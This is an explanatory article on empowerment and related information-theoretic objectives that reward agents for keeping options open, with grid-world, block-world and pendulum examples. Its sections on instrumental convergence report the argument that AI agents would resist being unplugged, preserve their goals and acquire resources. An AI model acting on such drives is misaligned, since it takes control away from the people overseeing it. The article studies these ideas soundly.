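# Empowerment, information-seeking and power-seeking: how objectives built on information relate to keeping options open

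## Information, control and power: the basic concepts

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Designers usually write the objective for a specific task, such as winning a game or reaching a door. Some researchers have tried objectives that specify no task and instead score a situation by how much control the agent has there, or by how much it can still learn. One of these is empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. An agent that maximises empowerment tends to stay where many different futures remain open to it. AI safety researchers have argued that agents with ordinary tasks may also gather control, because control helps with almost any task, and they count this among the dangers of advanced AI. The behaviour looks much the same in both cases, but the mathematics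 and the reasons for the behaviour differ.

### An agent in a world of states

Much of this research describes an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, define one as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The agent begins in some state and picks an action at each step. The transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

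A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which many authors call the discount rate. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. Some measures use a horizon instead, which is the number of future steps that a calculation covers. A discount rate fades the distant future gradually, while a horizon cuts it off, and an agent with a horizon of five steps is blind to anything that lies six steps away.

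Here, saying that an agent "wants" something means only that its objective gives a higher score to getting it. The definition also doesn't specify how much the agent knows. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent typically starts without knowing the transition function and has to discover what its actions do. Its sensors may also detect only part of the state.

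An extrinsic reward is one that somebody has written for the task, such as the score in a game. Intrinsic motivation is an objective computed from the agent's own interaction with its world, without any task reward. Aubret and colleagues compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which an intrinsic reward may depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment.

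### Uncertainty, information and capacity

Researchers who want a measure of control or knowledge that works in any environment have mostly turned to information theory. Its founding paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), set aside what messages mean. Shannon argued that what matters for engineering is that each message is selected from a set of possible messages. Intrinsic objectives based on this theory can likewise measure an agent's options or discoveries without regard to what those are good for. This makes them usable across different environments, but also a little worrying from a safety standpoint.

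Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, in which case n outcomes give log₂ n bits. A fair coin therefore has 1 bit of entropy and a choice among eight equally likely patterns has 3. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

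Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information, which is how many bits, on average, one random quantity tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Two independent quantities have zero mutual information. The second form of the equation shows that the measure is symmetric, so Y contains the same amount of information about X as X does about Y.

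A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. A telephone line is one example. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* also includes a disk drive, which writes a bit and later reads it back from the same place. An agent's actions form a channel similarly, with the action as the input and what the agent senses some steps later as the output.

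A switch and a lamp can stand in for MacKay's drive, which flips one bit in ten. "Up" should light the lamp and "down" should turn it off, but one time in ten the lamp does the reverse. If the agent chooses up and down equally often, the lamp is lit half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position reduces the uncertainty about the lamp to that of the bent coin, 0.469 bits. The mutual information between switch and lamp is the difference, 0.531 bits. If the agent instead chooses "up" nine times in ten, the lamp is lit 82% of the time and the mutual information drops to 0.211 bits. If the agent always chooses "up", it drops to zero, because only the faults then make the lamp vary.

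So the mutual information depends on how the agent happens to use the switch. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can give:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For this switch the even split is the best choice, and the capacity is about 0.53 bits.

That may seem low for a switch that works 90% of the time. Shannon addressed the same intuition with the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. On a line of pure noise, half the symbols would still arrive correctly by chance, but the line would transmit no information, since the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

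The formula also implies that a switch that does the opposite of what its label says half the time has zero capacity, while one that does so every time has a full bit, the same as a perfect switch, because its user can press the opposite of what the label suggests. The user has to know that the labels are reversed to do this, but capacity depends only on the channel. An agent facing an unfamiliar switch therefore formally has the full bit before it has found out what the switch does.

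Another reason to measure control by capacity is that mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish cause from effect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv make this point in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the paper that introduced empowerment, and note that capacity presupposes complete control over the input. In an example from Belikov, an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another has high mutual information between its action and its current state, but this is because the room determines the turn, and the turn may have no effect on what happens next.

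Measuring what an agent learns involves a different pair of quantities: its observations and the facts about its world that it is unsure about. An action's expected information gain is the average amount by which it will reduce the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Empowerment is also measured in bits, so the two are easy to confuse, but empowerment concerns how the agent can affect its sensor readings, whereas information gain concerns what it can learn from them.

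### Power as an end and power as a means

Philosophers distinguish between valuing a thing for its own sake (intrinsic or final value) and valuing it for what it leads to (instrumental value). Power can have either kind of value for an agent. Klyubin and colleagues made control the objective. An agent with a different objective may seek control because it helps with the agent's task.

The word "intrinsic" has two meanings here. Intrinsic motivation concerns where a reward comes from, while intrinsic value concerns why an agent wants something. Both meanings apply to an agent that maximises empowerment, because nobody supplies a task reward and the agent seeks control as an end in itself. But an agent can also have an extrinsic reward for winning at chess and value control only as a means to winning.

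The indirect route became famous through a chess example. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) restated the argument using an imagined robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win any more games if somebody unplugs it, so if it maximises expected wins, it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and money for chess books, because both would help it win. Searching for new resources gives it a reason to explore and to gather information through trade, spying or better sensors.

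Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which may be a fairly convergent goal among people today, though nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

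Of the limits Bostrom put on the thesis, the one about information bears most directly on agents that seek knowledge. In the standard formal model, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. Suppose a safe holds 80 coins and opens to one of eight equally likely codes, and the agent gets one try. A guess is worth 10 coins on average and the code is worth 80, so learning the code is worth 70. The code is worth nothing to an agent that will never go near the safe, though that agent would gain the same 3 bits by learning it. An agent that values knowledge as a means will therefore pass up most of what there is to know, while an agent whose objective is information gain does not select information by its usefulness for other goals.

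Seeking power as an end can similarly lead to different behaviour from seeking it as a means. The chess robot should give up money, time and even its own safety whenever doing so wins more games. An agent whose objective is control has reason to give up control only to gain more later. This contrast has limits, though. Bostrom observed that an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources indefinitely, if it gave up nothing to get them, so that it could repeatedly check that it had really made 32.

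Researchers dispute how far the convergence thesis holds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of the proposed convergent goals, including information, as forms of power, and lists keeping one's options open as another common candidate. He reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power-seeking among them, and that David Thorstad argues the existing theorems show less than their proponents claim. Tarsney himself concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict less than people hope. He proves that one cannot always say which of two options offers more power without substantive information about an agent's final goals, and in those cases the thesis makes no prediction. He expects it to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. This seems a fair starting point because it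 makes the answer depend on which options an agent faces and what exactly one means by power.

### A corridor with four rooms

A small example shows how the objectives differ. An agent stands in a corridor with four doors and must go through one. The door locks behind it, so the agent can't reverse its choice. No room has any reward of its own. The agent knows the layout and how each room works, with one exception.

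The workshop contains a panel with eight positions. At every step the agent can set the panel to any position, and the panel never fails. The agent already understands the panel completely, so it has nothing left to learn in the workshop.

In the archive, a screen shows a fixed three-bit code, such as 101. The agent has not seen the code and considers all eight possibilities equally likely. After one look at the screen, it will always know the code, but it can't change it.

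The static room also has a screen, which shows three new random bits at every step, like three tosses of a fair coin. The agent knows these odds in advance and cannot influence the bits, so its predictions never improve, however long it watches.

The off room ends all activity. After entering it, the agent takes no more actions and receives no more sensor readings.

The panel and the two screens can each show eight patterns, which amount to 3 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. Entropy alone therefore does not distinguish the three rooms. They differ in what selects the pattern and in what the agent knows. In the workshop the agent chooses the pattern, in the archive an old fact that the agent does not know determines it, and in the static room it is random.

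The door an agent takes may depend on whether it maximises empowerment, maximises expected information gain or has an ordinary task. With an ordinary task, the choice depends largely on what the task is. An agent that earns a reward whenever the panel stands at position five has a reason to enter the workshop. An agent that aims only to save electricity might well prefer the off room. Alexander Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single task by defining POWER as a normalised average, over many possible reward functions, of the best value an agent could obtain from a state.

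In ordinary life, seeking information and seeking control are hard to separate. Learning a trade usually gives a person some control, and having control usually makes it possible to learn more. The four rooms are designed to separate the two motives, which may or may not coincide in larger worlds. Do agents that seek control, agents that seek knowledge and agents that seek something else converge on the same states?

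## Empowerment in a grid world

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single objective that would suit any organism or robot. They looked for a pattern in what animals and people strive for when they have no particular plan. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello value mobility, the number of moves open to them. The researchers drew the rule "everything else being equal, keep your options open" from such cases. They suggested that this general preference might help individuals survive, so that evolution would not have to shape a response to every situation separately.

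To turn the rule into a number, they used the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to a later sensor reading. Starting from a given state, the agent could carry out many different sequences of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and each leads to some sensor reading Sₙ after the last action. The n-step empowerment of the state is

E = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Sₙ)

An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce either of two readings it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment.

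E is a capacity, so it describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the early research, stress that the agent does not carry out the action sequences that achieve the maximum. It uses E to score states, and typically takes the next step that leads to the highest-scoring state.

The formula is simpler in a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome. H(S|A) is then zero, so the mutual information equals H(S), which is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

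### Boxes, mazes and death

Klyubin and colleagues first put an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it could move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it was, and its sensor gave its position. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1) bits. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits. The value is the same everywhere on the grid, so empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

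They then added a box that filled one cell and calculated five-step empowerment around it in four versions of the world.

| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box cannot move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks movement, so an agent right next to it can reach 58 cells instead of 61. The agent loses the box's own cell and two cells far behind it. Sensing the box makes no difference because the box never moves. A pushable box allows more outcomes, since two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. An agent that senses the box can tell these outcomes apart, and its maximum empowerment of 7.79 bits corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions.

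In the remaining case, the agent can push the box but can't sense it. Its empowerment is exactly the same as on an empty grid, because the measure counts only effects that reach the agent's sensors. An empowerment maximiser would therefore be indifferent to side effects it can't sense, however large, unless they changed what it could later sense.

In a second experiment, the agent was in a 10 × 10 maze. Its five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped cells, from which it could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it could reach about 46. Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, so calculating only a few steps ahead roughly identified places that were central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues warn that nobody knows in general when this holds. It could fail if a large hall were just too far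 away to reach in the steps counted, because the hall would then add nothing to a cell's empowerment.

If the horizon is too short or too long, very different positions can get the same score. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny closed room scores as high as one in an open field. With 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell would have the same score. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer any place. Alexander Turner and colleagues later criticised the choice of horizon as arbitrary.

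Klyubin and colleagues point out in a footnote that if all actions have the same effect once an agent is dead, its empowerment drops to zero at death. An agent that maximises empowerment will then avoid being eaten by predators, even without a reward for surviving.

### Why noise is not control

The four rooms in the corridor example show what empowerment leaves out. In the workshop, the agent can set the panel to any of eight positions without error, so its empowerment there is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Its empowerment is zero in each of the other three rooms.

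In the static room, knowing the agent's action removes none of the 3 bits of uncertainty about the screen, so H(S) − H(S|A) is 3 − 3 = 0. The calculation is the same for the archive before the agent has read the code. After it has read the code, both terms are zero, as they are in the off room. This measure therefore gives an agent that has yet to read the code the same score, zero, as one that is switched off.

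*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for physical systems. A particle that drifts at random may end up in many places, but empowerment counts only the variety that the agent can bring about on purpose.

An agent's ignorance of its situation can lower the empowerment it calculates for itself, much as noise lowers empowerment. Suppose two rooms look identical, but "up" lights the lamp in one and "down" lights it in the other. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it considers both rooms equally likely, either action has an even chance of lighting the lamp, and the empowerment it calculates for itself is zero. Salge and colleagues report more generally that, averaged over situations, empowerment calculated without knowledge of the situation can never exceed empowerment calculated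 with it. The value therefore depends on whether one calculates it with full knowledge of the world or only with what the agent knows.

### Calculating it

When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting reachable states no longer works, and one has to search for the best distribution over action sequences. The standard method for small worlds is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs the probability p(s|a) of each reading s after each action sequence a, and it proceeds as follows:

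1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out p(s), the overall probability of each reading under the current mixture of sequences.
3. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summed over the readings. This is large if the sequence leads to readings that the mixture as a whole seldom produces.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
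5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

Suppose an agent has three buttons. The first always lights a red lamp, the second always lights a green one, and the third lights one of the two at random. At the start, each button has probability 1/3. The reliable buttons have d = 1 and the random one has d = 0, so the first estimate is 0.67 bits. After one update, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 bits. The next two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94 bits. As the random button's probability approaches zero, the estimate approaches 1 bit, which means the agent effectively has two options.

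The difficulty is the number of action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies this number by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten steps. Movable objects also multiply the number of possible readings.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this enumeration by training neural networks. They started from the other form of the mutual information, H(A) − H(A|S), which is the uncertainty about the actions that the final state removes. One network, the decoder, learns to infer from the starting state s and the final state s′ which actions the agent took. If q(a|s′,s) is the probability it gives to the actual actions, then

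I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + average of log q(a|s′,s)

In the workshop, an agent that picks panel positions at random has H(A) = 3 bits. A trained decoder can read the action off the panel, so log₂ q is zero and the estimate is 3 bits. If the agent picks at random among eight actions in the static room, the decoder's best guess is to give each action a probability of 1/8, so the average of log₂ q is −3 and the estimate is zero.

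Belikov shows that the gap between the two sides equals the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the true ones. A poor decoder can therefore only make the bound too low. In practice, the agent will underrate its control in places where the decoder has had little training. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) had this problem with a related method in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. Their agent tended to avoid new areas because it scored poorly there at first.

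Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in small rooms, giving their system only images of 20 × 20 pixels. The estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, and in a world of two rooms they accounted for 90% of the variation in the exact values. In another test, a key opened a door between two rooms. Empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door.

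Many current estimators for robots and other continuous systems use a different simplification. They approximate the effect of small pushes on the later state as linear, so that each independent direction of movement becomes a separate noisy channel. Tiomkin and colleagues then calculate

E = max of ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds in direction i, and σᵢ is the share of a limited power budget that the agent spends on it. A procedure called water-filling finds the best shares. It spends power on the most responsive directions first and may leave weak ones with none. The sensor noise in this model is essential. Without it, an agent that could measure its position with perfect precision would have infinite capacity.

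Tiomkin and colleagues used this method to have an agent with a weak motor swing up a hanging pendulum. The agent took about 13 seconds to bring the pendulum upright and then kept it balanced there. It received no reward for doing so, but empowerment is highest near the upright position because the pendulum responds strongly to small pushes there.

More recent papers extend the approach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds a sensor that selects which parts of the future state count. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) builds the empowerment calculation into a planner that tests possible movements as it runs. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from records of language models at work.

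### Letting the agent look

The grid and maze figures are for open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes all n actions in advance and doesn't use its sensors until the end. In a deterministic world this does not lower empowerment, because an agent that knows the rules and its starting point can predict everything it would see. Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most other scenarios too.

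Gregor and colleagues built a world where feedback makes a large difference. A narrow corridor leads to an open square with a floor like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other colour only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent into a trap from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was. An agent that watches its position always knows a safe move, but one that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of the colour under it and ends up in the trap. Open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low, and it falls as the horizon grows. An agent that maximised open-loop empowerment would stay in the corridor. Gregor and colleagues trained an agent to use feedback, and it learned to move around the square.

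They also compared trained agents in a four-room building of 25 × 25 cells, where random pushes disturbed every step. With 25 steps, the agent that used feedback could reliably reach the equivalent of about 46 different places, while the agent without feedback could reach fewer than five. Some of the difference may come from what the agents failed to learn, but a gap this large suggests that Salge and colleagues were too optimistic about noisy worlds.

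Feedback creates a problem for the mathematics, however. Suppose the agent in the static room copies each pattern from the screen into its next action. Its actions and observations now share 3 bits per copied pattern, yet it still controls nothing. Philippe Capdepuy proposed solving this with directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990. For actions A and observations O it is

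I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁)

summed over the steps i. Each term measures how much the actions so far tell about the current observation beyond what earlier observations already told. For the copying agent every term is zero, because a new random pattern doesn't depend on anything the agent has done.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on a conservation law for this quantity. The total information the two sequences share is the sum of what flows from actions to observations and what flows from observations to actions. In the static room, all of it flows from the screen to the agent.

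Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can achieve, including policies that react to what the agent has seen. It usually counts every observation along the way, as in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), while the original open-loop measure counts only the final one. The closed-loop value can't be smaller than the open-loop value, because a fixed sequence of actions is one of the policies allowed and the final observation is counted either way. Over five steps in the workshop, the original measure gives 3 bits and counting every observation gives 15, although the agent has no more control over the panel. It is therefore risky to compare figures from different papers unless they use the same form. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion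 for computing the closed-loop quantity step by step, much as planners compute expected reward.

### Agents that rebuild their world

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let an agent alter its surroundings, whereas the agent in the maze could only walk to a better place. The world was a small three-dimensional grid of blocks, modelled loosely on the computer game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions. It could move in four directions, take or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It had an exact model of how the world worked.

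Before each move, the agent considered the state that each of its twelve actions would lead to. From each state, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. Checking every sequence would have taken about 15 quadrillion simulations per state, so the agent used the sample to get a rough estimate, which tended to miss locations that few sequences reach. Because only the agent's location counted, its empowerment measured mobility.

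The first experiment used a block of ground 3 cells wide, 3 deep and 5 high, with three layers of air above. The researchers ran the same program with three different bodies for 1,000 turns each. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the material to build staircases to the upper levels. One that could fly destroyed the blocks in the middle of the world, because they only got in its way. The third could neither fly nor climb, and it mostly stayed where it was, because a hole would have trapped it. The places it could have reached by digging still added to its score, even though it could not have come back.

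The flying and climbing agents each produced a world that suited their own body better than the other's. As the climbing agent worked, the researchers also calculated the empowerment a flying agent would have had in its position. This value varied erratically and was usually lower than the climber's own.

Next, they divided a world with a stream of lava. Touching it would kill the agent and reduce its empowerment to zero. The agent typically picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream as a bridge within 50 turns, and crossed to the larger side. It compared only the states one action ahead, so it didn't plan the bridge, but each step towards building it happened to raise the number of places the agent could reach.

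In the last experiment, lava spread across the surface every five turns. Most often the agent placed a block level with the lava and used it as an island. In other runs it dug a shelter, closed the roof and excavated tunnels, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. All runs started from the same position, so these differences came from the random sampling. The agent survived all of the roughly 50 observed trials.

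Salge and colleagues point out that a large penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive. Such an agent would only have avoided the lava. Their agent also built bridges and tunnels that nobody had asked for. This looks a lot like what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot, although the block-world agent had no further goal.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about more capable systems. The worlds were tiny and deterministic, the agent knew their rules perfectly, and it was alone in them. The climbing agent did not keep building forever. In the plotted run, its empowerment levelled off after about 700 turns and it then stayed near the top of its staircase, though a larger world or a longer horizon might have given it more to do. Conflict is also possible when other agents are present. In their earlier introduction, Salge and colleagues describe simulations by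 Capdepuy in which several agents each maximised their own empowerment. In some, all the agents ended up with high empowerment, but in others one agent could gain only at another's expense.

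## Other objectives that reward keeping options open

Empowerment is one of several option-keeping objectives, which score a state by the range of futures still open from it. These objectives sound almost the same when put into words, but in the corridor with four rooms they lead the agent through different doors. To compare them, suppose the agent has the same eight buttons in the workshop, the archive and the static room. In the workshop each button sets the panel to one of its positions, and in the other two rooms the buttons do nothing.

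### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, started from physics. An ordinary entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that it can realise in many different ways, which is why a stretched chain molecule tends to curl up. They applied the same idea to whole future paths. The causal path entropy of a starting state x₀ over a time τ is

S(x₀,τ) = −k Σ Pr(path|x₀) ln Pr(path|x₀)

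summed over all paths of length τ that begin at x₀, where k is a physical constant that sets the units. The force is T∇S. It pushes the system in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, with a strength set by T.

In one simulation, a large disc represented an animal. A small disc lay within its reach, and a third was stuck inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The force acted only on the large disc, which knocked the small disc into the tube and released the third. The large disc could then push the third disc around too. Path entropy covers every part of the system, so freeing the disc increased it. In another simulation, the force made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Such behaviour appeared only if the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough, for example longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

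The formula counts variety the same way whether or not an agent produces it. Counting only what the panel and the screens show, the static room generates 3 bits of path entropy at every step, while the archive and the off room generate none. The workshop generates 3 bits only if something presses its buttons completely at random, so the force favours the static room, and the workshop can at best match it. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic, whereas empowerment still works in a deterministic world.

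Tiomkin and colleagues derived a related measure that leaves out the noise. It is the capacity of the channel from a single action to the whole path that follows, and they call it a "kicked" version because the agent pushes the system only once, at the start. It equals 3 bits in the workshop and zero elsewhere. An agent that maximised it swung up their pendulum in about 10 seconds, slightly faster than one that maximised ordinary empowerment.

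The original formula may not produce the behaviour that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, pointed out that in discrete time, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. In the published examples, the random pushes are equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same amount wherever the particle is. The total is then the same for every starting state, so the force is zero.

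Kappen considered some ways to resolve the problem. Walls that absorbed the particle would make the entropy depend on position, but the walls in the original paper are elastic, and he argued that bounces leave the entropy unchanged. Unobserved variables might explain the puzzle with the tube, but not the simpler examples such as the pole. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite, and replacing it with a relative entropy requires a reference process that the original paper doesn't specify.

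*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement of ignorance and gives every available path the same probability. This reading might escape the objection, because the entropy is then the logarithm of the number of available paths, which can be lower next to a wall. But these are no longer the probabilities with which a physical system takes its paths, so the reading works better as a rule for choosing actions than as a claim about physics.

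Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were also sceptical of the broader claims, complaining in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave like this. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper as the kind of "what if" reasoning that physicists often use. But he criticised a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, which advertised software that could make money trading stocks and gave little evidence for it.

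### Maximum occupancy

Path entropy in the original sense describes what a system might do. The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for variety in what it actually does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents move in order to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible, and that they eat and stay safe only so that they can keep moving. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of

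Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

Here H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s. H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state once the action is fixed, which comes from the environment. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only measure that satisfies three conditions: rarer paths must give a larger gain, the gain must vary smoothly with probability, and the gains from the parts of a path must add up to the gain from the whole.

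An agent that always presses the same button in the workshop scores zero under this objective, though its empowerment there is still 3 bits. Acting at random all the time is usually a bad policy too, because the agent has to be careful enough to stay alive. A dead agent has only one "action" left forever, so it scores zero from then on.

The main demonstration used a building with four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. Moving used up energy, and an agent without energy could not move. With α at 1 and β at 0, the agent roamed through all four rooms and, unless the portions of food were small, visited every location. When its energy was low, it walked to the food with little or no variation. For comparison, the researchers used an agent that maximised food and acted at random just often enough to live as long as the first agent. This second agent spent most of its time around one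 food source.

In the corridor example, the same setting makes the agent indifferent between the workshop, the archive and the static room, even though the buttons work in only one of them. The agent can choose freely among eight buttons in each room, so each room is worth 3 bits per step. The optimal policy chooses each door with a probability proportional to e raised to γ times the value of the room behind it. With γ at 0.9, the agent would enter the off room about once in 400 million choices.

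If β is positive, the static room scores highest, because its random patterns add 3β bits at every step. In a belief-based version of the principle, the first look at the archive's code would also add to the score, but only once. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether noise attracts agents by making those in one of the four rooms jump to a random neighbouring cell whatever they did. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that room, while those with a higher γ spent less because they gave more weight to the risk of not reaching food.

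The β term can also produce behaviour that looks kind. In another experiment, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, since the agent gained only from being able to operate it. With β equal to α, it was open nearly all the time, because a pet with more room produces more entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent had no measure of what was good for the pet, and any other source of randomness would have worked just as well.

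A small change to the formula can remove the preference for having options. Some reinforcement learning methods reward an agent for staying close to a default policy that picks all actions with equal probability. This resembles rewarding entropy, but it subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions in each state, so a state with eight buttons is worth no more than a state with two.

### Skills that lead to different places

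Skill discovery also rewards an agent for using its options, but it counts outcomes instead of actions. In the method of Gregor and colleagues, called Variational Intrinsic Control, a skill is a policy with a rule for when to stop. The agent picks a skill Z in a starting state s₀, follows it, and ends in a state S_f. It maximises

I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|S_f,s₀)

over how it carries out the skills and, in the full version, over how often it picks each one. The score is high if there are many skills and the final state reveals which one the agent followed. Two skills that always end in the same place count as one. If every "skill" is a fixed sequence of actions, the largest value of this quantity is the original empowerment.

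One of their experiments shows that randomness the agent can't control adds nothing to its score. The agent saw a picture of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one. The program then picked a random handwritten example of the new digit from a collection of 60,000 images, so there were billions of possible pictures but only 100 possible pairs of digits. After training with skills of ten actions, the agent scored 4.6 nats, or about 6.6 bits. This corresponds to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes, which means the agent had learned to control almost completely which of the 100 pairs it reached.

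DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", is a popular later method by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) describes its objective, which in symbols is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The first term requires every state along the way, not just the last, to help reveal the skill. The last term penalises skills that differ only in their actions, so an agent earns nothing by assigning each skill a different dead button. The middle term rewards varied behaviour, so pressing dead buttons at random still earns something.

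DIAYN also gives every skill the same fixed probability, regardless of the agent's state. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) reports that fixing the probabilities helped with difficult control tasks, but argues that this abandons the original motivation for such skills, because the agent never learns which ones suit its current state. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) notes that setting the number of skills in advance creates another limit. An agent with 30 skills can never score above log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, however much control it has.

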